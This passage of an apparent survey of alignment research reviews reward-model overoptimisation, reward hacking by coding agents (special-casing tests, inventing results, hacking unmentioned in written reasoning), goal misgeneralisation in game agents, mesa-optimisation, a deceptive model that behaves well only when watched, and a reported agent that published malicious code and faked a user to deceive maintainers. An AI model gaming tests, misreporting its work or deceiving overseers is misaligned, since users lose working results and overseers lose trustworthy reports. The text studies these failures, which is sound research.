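To find out when this proxy fails, researchers would have to keep asking people to judge the optimised answers, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model that had 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing.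 The gold score was by definition the true objective in this experiment, so they could measure the true objective as often as they liked.

They optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers to a question and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The language model's weights do not change, and a larger *n* means more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores are used to update the weights step by step. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

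One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Ranked by a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which scored well on both. Scores on single questions are erratic, and the gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions.

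### Where the curve peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the answers by KL divergence. For each answer the optimised model gives, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely it is to give that answer than the original model was. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. For best-of-*n* sampling it is about ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so no one has to estimate it from data. They defined the distance *d* as its square root and fitted two formulas for the gold score *R*, which averages 0 for the original model:

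- best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the proxy. The best-of-*n* curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. That happens at a distance of α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen for illustration, the curve looks like this:

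| Answers sampled | Distance | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

The first ten answers bring most of the benefit, and the decline after the peak is slow. With a worse proxy, for which β doubles to 0.4, the peak comes at about 12 answers and is half as high.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a distance d of about 2.7, where the gold score is about 1.4. The formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

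Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers. The formula then predicted the results well when they sampled up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after all the data were in.

Gao and colleagues also asked why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. The theorems about noisy scores showed that independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues think that optimisation mainly pushes answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it when it no longer helps.

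The gold model is also only a model. When answers are far from the originals, it too is scoring text unlike anything in its training data, so a falling gold score might reflect its own mistakes. Two other findings make this less likely to be the full explanation. Nisan Stiennon and others reported in 2020 that over-optimising a reward model for summaries produced summaries that people judged to be worse. Rafael Rafailov and others, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), studied methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4 to compare the language model's answers with human-written ones, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results.

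### Better proxies and limits on drift

When Gao and colleagues held the language model and the amount of data fixed, larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined less. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model had less effect than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both.

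Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons *M* from 600 to 300,000 and found the best gold score each proxy could reach with up to 8,192 answers per question. They argue that the gain is roughly proportional to

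√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If *K* is much smaller than ln *M*, the developer wastes information in the data. If it is much larger, the model drifts further than the data can justify and risks overoptimisation.

This makes data an expensive remedy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the cost of labelling by 500 but raises √(ln *M*) by only about 40%. The exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns, because for the smallest proxy, ln *M* fitted the peaks almost as well as √(ln *M*), and slightly better when the labels were noisy.

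In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the usual penalty on KL divergence worked only by stopping the model earlier. The gold score at any given KL distance from the initial model was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. A penalty can therefore keep the gold score from falling after its peak without raising the peak.

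Replacing the proxy during optimisation could do more. If developers collect fresh labels and train a new reward model *k* times, the formula predicts an extra gold score of βd ln *k*. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, four rounds would raise the score at the old peak from about 1.4 to 3.2. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that another remedy, combining several reward models, reduces overoptimisation, but one of those papers concludes that it doesn't eliminate reward hacking. Rafailov and others found that penalising length did not cure the problem and may have made it worse.

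### When stronger agents do worse

Reward models are learned, so their flaws are hard to describe. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards by hand, each paired with a "true" reward used only for evaluation. The agents controlled traffic, set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, gave insulin to a simulated diabetic, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each reward, the researchers trained networks of very different sizes, in some settings up to 10,000 times larger than the smallest.

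| Setting | Flaw in the reward | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Counts average speed instead of commuting time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Sudden fall |
| Epidemic | Counts health costs too little | No fall |
| Epidemic | Ignores political costs | Sudden fall |
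| Riverraid | Counts smooth movement too little | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No fall |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Gradual fall |

The reward for average speed shows how a sudden fall in performance can happen. The agent controls a car that has to join a busy motorway. With small networks, the car merged and slowed the other cars slightly. With larger ones, it stopped on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway never had to brake. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commuting time because the stopped car made no progress. An engineer who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this behaviour.

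In most cases where reward hacking occurred, the flawed and true rewards were still positively correlated, but no hacking occurred when the correlation was very high.

Four of the nine flawed rewards did no harm as networks grew, so more optimisation pressure on a flawed objective does not always make things worse. In Riverraid, the penalty for shooting even helped, with larger networks flying better, surviving longer and earning more points by passing checkpoints. The kind of pressure also mattered. Giving too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid agent for longer on a reward with this flaw, the true reward rose and then fell.

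Two of the five failures depend on what one counts as the true goal. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They scored worse on the true reward because early restrictions can be unpopular. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more of the drug. The true reward was based on the expected cost to a patient with little money, so a richer patient might consider the same agent an improvement.

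### The missing comparison

Both groups increased the optimisation pressure and found that the true score fell, as the optimisation view predicts. But the objective was flawed in every run. Separating the effect of the pressure from the effect of the flaw would also require applying the same pressure to a correct objective.

If best-of-*n* sampling picks the answer with the highest gold score, a larger sample cannot lower the average gold score. We therefore know without an experiment that any fall under a proxy must come from a flaw in the proxy. Training offers no such guarantee, because a network trained on the true reward might still learn something that works in training and fails elsewhere, and larger networks can be harder to train. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the flawed reward often rose while the true one fell, so the larger networks are unlikely to have simply learned badly.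 But this doesn't show how they would have behaved if trained on the true reward.

Gao and colleagues came closer to a proper comparison by varying the size of the proxy. At a given distance from the initial policy, the better proxies did less harm, which is good evidence that the flaw contributed to the harm. But even their best proxy was imperfect, so the experiment can't show whether failures would disappear with a perfect one.

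### Reward hacking on coding tasks

Developers of coding models now rely heavily on automatic tests. The model gets a reward when its program passes, so no reward model is needed to predict what a person would think of the program. But the tests are also a proxy, because a program can pass them without doing what the user wanted.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data and tracing faults in logs. Each job had an honest solution and some natural shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. A selection of the results shows how much the models differed:

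| Model | Tasks solved | Runs with hacking, standard tasks | Runs with hacking, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models, which share an architecture and pre-training, offer the best evidence about how training affects hacking. V3 then learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning and hacked about 23 times as often on standard tasks. But their whole post-training differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lead to frequent hacking. According to Thaman, it was part of how Anthropic trained the Claude 4.5 models, which hardly hacked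 at all.

General ability doesn't explain the differences in hacking either. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved nearly the same share of tasks, but only o3 hacked often. All 13 models hacked more often on the hard versions of the tasks, which offered the same shortcuts but took about twice as many steps to solve honestly. For models with hacking rates near zero, the increases were too small to be convincing individually.

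Newer models still look for shortcuts. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) tested recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, on 20 hard problems from three large software projects. Nearly every model tried to find an existing solution instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui chose the problems partly because they were hard enough to provoke this, so the result doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary work. Some of the searches Gui counts also resemble things an honest engineer might do.

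Gui had removed the solutions beforehand, so the searches could not raise the models' scores. The objective in these runs was therefore not at fault, if a flawed objective is one that scores the unwanted act above the wanted one. Gui believes that the models learned the habit earlier, in training environments that accidentally contained the answers. If so, the flawed objective was the one used in training, and the models were acting on what they had learned there instead of maximising their present score. This explanation is plausible, but Gui did not examine the models' training.

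### Does hacking grow with ability?

Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards more. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found the opposite in *SpecBench* (2026). They asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as sorting or filtering in a database. Hidden tests checked whether these features worked together, as the written instructions required. They define reward hacking as the gap between the share of visible tests a program passes and the share of hidden tests it passes.

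Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but the less capable models, as measured by a general knowledge exam, did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden test results grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the software. Letting an agent revise its work for longer did not reliably shrink the gap, and sometimes widened it.

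The gap tends to overstate hacking. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the inputs of the visible tests, which is hard to call an honest attempt. But a program whose features work separately and fail together may just be badly written. Weaker models write more bad programs, which could explain at least part of the trend.

The two results are compatible even apart from this. Pan and colleagues' larger agents found strategies that the smaller ones had missed, and those strategies raised the flawed score but lowered the true one. In Zhao and colleagues' tasks, even the weaker models could reach a nearly perfect visible score, so greater ability mostly improved how well the software actually worked. A stronger system will probably exploit a flawed objective more when the exploit is hard to find, and less when the exploit is easy but the intended solution is hard.

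### Whether models know

Language models often have some idea of what their users want, whereas a dust-collecting robot that empties its own bin presumably has none. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited faults in how their tasks were scored. METR, which evaluates frontier models independently of their makers, found that the models showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed such strategies when asked.

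Telling a model what the user wants may not be enough to prevent reward hacking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports one test in which a model hacked in 80% of attempts. When prompted to use only methods the designer likely intended, it hacked in 95%. The increase may be due to chance, but the instruction did not stop the hacking.

Thaman read the reasoning that some models write out before they act. In 72% of the runs with hacking, the model gave an explicit reason, usually presenting the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. One model that had invented its results described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". In the other 28%, the model gave none, so someone monitoring only the written reasoning would have missed the hacking.

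Given these findings, ignorance of what the user wants is unlikely to explain much of the hacking. A model that knows what its user wants and does something else is misaligned in Christiano's sense, because it is not trying to help. But what a model says when questioned is weak evidence of why it acted as it did. Training may have taught it to disapprove of cheating when asked about it and, separately, to pass tests by whatever means worked.

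### Better graders and Christiano's warning

Hacking often becomes rarer when developers repair the objective. After Thaman tightened the checks, protected the grading files and restricted what the models could read, the share of runs with hacking fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed. Since the models were the same, the loopholes must have accounted for most of the hacking Thaman had measured. But closing loopholes doesn't change what the models are disposed to do, and Gui's models kept searching for loopholes when none were left.

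People also introduce new flaws without noticing. MIRI recounts how OpenAI trained with a reward model that gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The trained models learned to mention them, OpenAI used their outputs to train further models, and several models ended up fixated on creatures, though nobody had intended this.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and helped to develop training from human feedback, expects failures of this general kind to become far more dangerous. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that the risk of AI taking over within three years was high. According to Field's (2026) paraphrase in *'Sock puppets'*, a report for Forbes Australia, he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued that training rewards AI for high scores rather than teaching it to genuinely help people, and that systems are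 learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent published malicious code to complete a challenge and then created a fake user to persuade the software's human maintainers to accept it.

The example shows an agent deceiving people in pursuit of a task, but not that the reward used in training caused the deception. The experiments on flawed objectives support a narrower part of the warning, that optimising a score can reduce what the score was supposed to measure, but they can't support a date for a takeover.

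Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, according to the summary in *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview (Patel, 2026). But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Thaman's and Zhao's tests could expose hacking because people knew what a correct result looked like. Hacking will be harder to expose in work that nobody can check.

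## Experiments in which the objective was right and the behaviour was still wrong

The experiments on reward hacking lacked a correct objective for comparison. In a game, an experimenter can decide the aim and reward exactly that. If flawed objectives were the only source of misalignment, an agent trained on such a reward might play badly, but it would not skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

### A coin that moved

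*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles that kill on contact to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the end of the level, next to a wall. After training, they moved the coin to random places the character could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

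The agent did collect some coins. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment with the same amount of training, and the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it almost as often, in 55.50% of levels, because a character running through a level often hits the coin by accident. The trained agent may owe its small advantage to being better at staying alive.

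In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested whether the coin mattered by making it invisible, and their agent scored almost exactly as before. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it would have, so the coin may have influenced its behaviour slightly.

Collecting the coin earns 10 points and running past it earns nothing, so the reward is higher for the wanted act than for the unwanted one. This agent scored poorly on the reward it was trained to increase, unlike the boat that circled in a lagoon, which had a high score.

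Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents far more likely to go for the coin, and doing it in more levels helped more. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. The reward was the same in all these runs, so the levels must account for the difference.

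### Which goal the agent had learned

The agent could have been running to the right or heading for the end wall, and Langosco and colleagues found a way to distinguish the two. Their training method uses a network with two outputs, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts how much reward is still to come. The training program uses the critic's predictions to judge the actor's moves. These predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, it went through and kept running right in all 114 cases, although the critic's prediction was typically highest just before the wall. Training on one correct reward had produced a different wrong goal in each part of the network, running right in the actor and reaching the wall in the critic.

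They found similar failures in three other games.

| Game | What earned reward in training | What changed afterwards | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese, always in the top right corner | The cheese could be anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | The maze held a yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
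| Keys and chests | Opening chests, each of which used up a key; chests outnumbered keys two to one | Keys outnumbered chests two to one | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the third game, the agent sometimes spent the rest of its time trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a proxy that is easier to learn than the real goal, or that comes up more often. For example, an agent that counts every key as a success will succeed more often than one that counts only opened chests. But this is only a tendency, and they could not predict which proxy an agent would learn.

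### Why skill makes it worse

Shah and colleagues found another case in an agent that a different team had built. The agent moved around a three-dimensional world and had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order sometimes led the way, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route. When Shah and colleagues swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent still followed it, navigating around the obstacles but repeatedly losing reward. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though it could observe its past rewards and so had the information it needed to stop following.

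Training did not reward the agent for following its partner, but it included an extra objective for predicting the partner's position. This may have made following easier to learn, so the case is slightly less clear-cut than CoinRun.

When Shah and colleagues instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. That is also a failure to generalise, but an agent that does nothing useful loses little. Shah and colleagues reserve the term goal misgeneralisation for a system that, in the new situation, could achieve the intended goal with a little adjustment but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. The definition doesn't require the system to want anything or to contain a representation of a goal.

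*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why greater ability can make such failures more harmful, even when the reward used in training was correct. An agent might plan with two learned components, one that predicts the results of each action and one that rates those results. Better predictions usually help an agent cope with new situations, but if the ratings are systematically wrong, better predictions help it reach the wrong results.

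### Two models that training cannot tell apart

Shah and colleagues extend the argument to more powerful systems with a thought experiment. One very knowledgeable model does its task as its designers intended. Another has a goal they would hate, but behaves well because it knows they may shut it down if it doesn't. Both models act identically throughout training, so any score based only on behaviour will be the same for both, even if the designers have specified it perfectly.

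Using more varied levels, the remedy that worked in CoinRun, is much weaker here. It exposed the difference between pursuing the coin and running to the right because the agent did not hide it. A model that behaves well whenever it might be caught would pass more varied tests too. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest looking at a model's internal computation as well as its outputs, or using other models to help find its faults, though they warn that a deceptive model might also learn to deceive the tools for looking inside it.

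The comparison shows that good behaviour in training doesn't reveal which model one has. It gives no reason to think the deceptive model is more likely. That depends on which solutions training tends to find, which Shah and colleagues say their framework cannot predict.

### A search inside the network

One influential explanation still attributes such failures to optimisation, but to optimisation by the trained system itself. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimised for from what it optimises. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle only because a designer searched for a shape that would, and the cap itself does no searching. They call a system an optimiser only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside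 it.

Training is an optimiser in this sense, and the network it produces may sometimes be one too, for example if it predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call training the base optimiser and such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. Programmers write the base optimiser's objective, called the base objective. The network's own objective, the mesa-objective, is whatever training happened to find that produced good results.

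Human evolution is an analogy for this failure. It selected people for passing on their genes, but people pursue other things and can plan in ways that defeat that objective, such as deciding not to have children. In a machine learning example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors, or to seek red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to seek red things would navigate efficiently to the furniture.

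This gives two problems to solve:

- outer alignment, which means closing the gap between what the programmers want and the objective they write down;
- inner alignment, which means closing the gap between that objective and the one the trained network pursues.

The dust-collecting robot that empties its own bin shows a failure of outer alignment. If the robot that drives to windows chooses its route by comparing possible routes, its behaviour is a failure of inner alignment.

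Shah and colleagues describe a flight-booking assistant whose inner gap is easy to calculate. The assistant watches Alice choose flights, looks for weights on cost, stops and night travel that predict her choices, and then books whichever flight scores highest. Alice's true weights are −1 per unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night, but the assistant happens to learn +1, −5 and +2.

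| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, night, costs 7 (Alice's past choice) | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, night, costs 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, day, costs 8 | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's chosen flight first in both of the example's past choices, because she took the non-stop flight each time and every alternative had a stop. The assistant therefore has perfect accuracy. Now suppose she must choose between two non-stop flights, a daytime one that costs 4 and a night one that costs 9. Her own scores would be −4 and −12, but the assistant scores them 4 and 11, so it books the expensive night flight.

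The assistant causes harm by maximising, so the theorems about flawed proxies apply to it, with the learned weights as the proxy. On this account, the optimisation view is right that the harm comes from maximising a flawed proxy, but wrong to locate that proxy in the training objective. Repairing the objective would not help, because predicting Alice's choices accurately was a reasonable objective.

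But the assistant searches because its designers built it to. The game experiments don't show whether training produces networks that search. Langosco and colleagues say that they have not demonstrated mesa-optimisation and that goal misgeneralisation can happen without it. A habit of running right would explain everything their CoinRun agent did. The actor didn't stop at the wall, as it would have if it had been searching for the situations its own critic rated highest.

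Hubinger and colleagues also define an optimiser by its internal workings, so a system's behaviour alone cannot show whether it is one. They acknowledge that it is very poorly understood when training produces optimisers. Preventing training from producing them might be one way to avoid the inner alignment problem.

### Whether a network seeks its reward

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this way of talking misleads people about reward. He wrote, "What reward actually does is reinforce computations which lead to it." *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) quotes this passage and describes an experiment that grew out of the idea.

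Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the network has just carried out, such as those for recognising a crisp packet and reaching for it. Unless the network was already computing something about the button, the press does not strengthen any computation about it. The robot might later learn that it could get reward by pressing the button, yet have no inclination to do so.

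Turner accepts that training selects for networks that get a lot of reward. He denies that this makes them seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies it. In the original CoinRun levels, for example, collecting the coin, reaching the wall and running right all happened together. Hubinger and colleagues use the comparison with evolution to show how one optimiser can produce another with a different objective, whereas Turner uses it to show that the objective used for selection need not become anybody's goal at all.

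Turner therefore objects to dividing the problem in two. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) describes a common strategy in which developers capture what they want in a loss function, train the AI with it, and get the AI to care only about optimising that function. The first step needs a function so good that a clever system could maximise it without doing harm, which Turner calls "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He sees a loss function as a tool for shaping a network, so it doesn't have to resemble what it produces. The cleaning robot, for example, learns good habits from a flawed reward if its training ends before it discovers the trick with its bin.

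Turner's argument seems logically right, but a network that doesn't seek reward may still seek something its makers didn't want, as the CoinRun agent did, and the argument gives no way to predict what that will be. Developers who give up on finding a function that is safe to maximise need some other way to know which habits their training is strengthening.

Critics have also questioned the argument's scope. Turner was discussing methods that reinforce past behaviour, not systems that learn a model of the world and use it to plan for reward. Varied training may also erode the distinction. An agent that always runs right, for example, fails once some levels have the coin on the left. Each new kind of task breaks some link between reward and what used to accompany it, whereas a system that worked out what the grader wanted and aimed for it would succeed at all of them.

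Language models have made direct pursuit of reward more plausible. They have read about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have computations about grading that this training can strengthen. Turner has since accepted this argument and now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022. In Thaman's tests, models often gave explicit reasons for taking a shortcut, such as the need to produce a valid submission in time.

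Turner replies that passing a test by an unintended route is different from caring about the reward signal. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may be using a loose phrase for doing well, copying how AI systems talk in stories, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or pursuing it for its own sake. He points to an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led Claude towards changing its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong and general desire for reward in that model, but not against the weaker claim that training can teach models to think about how people will grade them and to act on it.

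### Training only on honest answers

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner tested whether such thinking could spread even when every answer in the training data was honest. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and programming problems that each had one incorrect test case. A program could pass all the tests only by including a special case for the incorrect one, which they counted as a hack.

Azarbal and colleagues made their data in three steps:

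1. They asked the model for solutions under an instruction to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases, with a warning that it would otherwise get no reward. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They threw away the hacks. For each problem they drew up to ten attempts and kept an honest one if they could. Another model judged the solutions, and the researchers also checked by hand, removing two or three hacks the judge had missed.
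3. They trained the model on the 146 remaining examples, with the instruction to pass the tests deleted.

The model learned by imitating complete examples, each with some written reasoning followed by a correct program, so there was no reward in the usual sense.

After training, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers trained on honest answers but kept the instruction, the rate of hacking fell. Azarbal and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasoning in the training examples. They found that the model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test listed 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model wrote that it could build a workaround for the incorrect expectation,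 then wrote the correct program. Training on such examples without the instruction teaches a model to bring up workarounds unprompted.

Another possible explanation is that a model's outputs carry hidden statistical traces of its state, which affect a copy of the same model but not a different one. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot before training. In every model, though, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in, so hidden traces cannot fully explain the result.

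The experiment is small and covers one kind of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. It also lacks an important comparison with training on the programs alone, which should remove most of the effect if the reasoning is to blame. Azarbal and colleagues agreed with readers who said this was worth testing. They also say that their method is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

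"Perfect labels" refers only to the final answers. The training objective scored every word the model imitated, including the thoughts about workarounds, so a defender of the optimisation view can reasonably say that it rewarded something nobody wanted. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than CoinRun that a correct objective can fail. It is better evidence for Turner's claim that how a model reaches an answer matters as well as the answer. Developers who reward a model whenever its program is correct also strengthen whatever reasoning came before it, however well they check the program.

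### Was the goal ever specified?

The same defender can make the broader reply that the designers in the game experiments failed to specify what they wanted. If every coin in training lies beside a wall, the training data don't determine whether the agent should seek coins or walls, so it could learn either.

This argument has considerable merit. Shah and colleagues themselves describe the feedback as "underspecified", not incorrect. Moving the coin in 2% of levels largely fixed the problem, as one would expect if the data had left the goal open. In the maze with the gem, an agent that had seen only yellow lines could not know whether its makers cared about colour or shape. There may not even have been a right answer, since perhaps the makers had never thought about it.

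But the reply expands the meaning of "objective" to include the choice of training levels. The coin reward itself gives the right score in every possible level, including the ones where the agent failed. The practical advice also changes, from specifying a better reward to collecting better examples, which helps an engineer who knows which examples are missing.

Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the Covid pandemic, when she met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic it keeps booking restaurants, and it might even try to talk her out of a video call. No one would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data, and countless other facts about the world also stay fixed during training. They also cite a real program for classifying skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained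 a ruler. If an objective counts as right only when the training data cover every such feature, no learned system has ever had a right objective.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its training data contain the information it needs to learn the right one. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent gains a point for each apple it eats and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields destroy monsters but earn no points. The agent trained on 25-move games, in which monsters were nearly always present, so it made sense to collect shields first. In 200-move games it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant eating fewer apples. In training it had earned points for apples and never for shields, but it had met too few situations in which ignoring this difference lowered its score. Agents trained on 100-move games behaved almost exactly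 like those trained on 200-move games.

Langosco and colleagues saw something similar when they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region near the corner of the maze. The cheese was no longer always in the corner, but the agent continued to rely on the corner until the region was quite large. Gaps in the data make such failures possible, but whether they happen depends partly on the tendency of training to settle on whatever is easiest to learn.

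Continuing to learn from a correct reward doesn't always correct an agent's behaviour quickly, though it might have taught the earlier agent not to run past coins. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent that never stops learning earns a point for each tree it chops down. Trees grow back faster when more are standing, so the best policy is to chop sparingly. At first the agent is clumsy, and any improvement in its chopping raises its reward. Once it becomes good at chopping, it usually clears the whole forest, and its reward stays near zero for a long time before it learns to chop sparingly. In versions where trees could not grow back from nothing, the forest never recovered.

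With a correct objective, more training first improved the results, then ruined them, and finally improved them again. Under the flawed reward model that Gao and colleagues studied, the true score also rose and then fell, but the proxy score kept rising. The chopping agent's own reward collapsed along with the forest. Experimenters can therefore use the reward to tell the two kinds of failure apart, provided they can still measure it after things go wrong. Further training can fix the failure under a correct objective, but only if the damage is reversible, which was also Wiener's condition.

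Outside games it is harder to tell whether a failure comes from the reward or from goal misgeneralisation, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can occur at once. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues first suspected goal misgeneralisation. The model might have trained mostly on innocent questions, where an informative answer is always a good one, and then answered a harmful question in the same way. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, which would mean the reward was wrong. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the raters had disagreed with one another, and Shah and colleagues did not settle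 on an explanation.

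## Experiments in which narrow training changed conduct broadly

A defender of the optimisation view can say that the CoinRun agent's training levels did not determine its goal. Experiments on language models allow a cleaner comparison. Researchers can train two copies of a model to give the same answers and change only the requests, so that an answer that betrays the user in one copy's training serves the user in the other's. Since both copies go through the same kind of optimisation towards the same outputs, any difference in how they then behave on unrelated questions must come from the difference in requests.

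### Flawed code without a warning

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They first released the result in February 2025 and later published an extended version in *Nature*.

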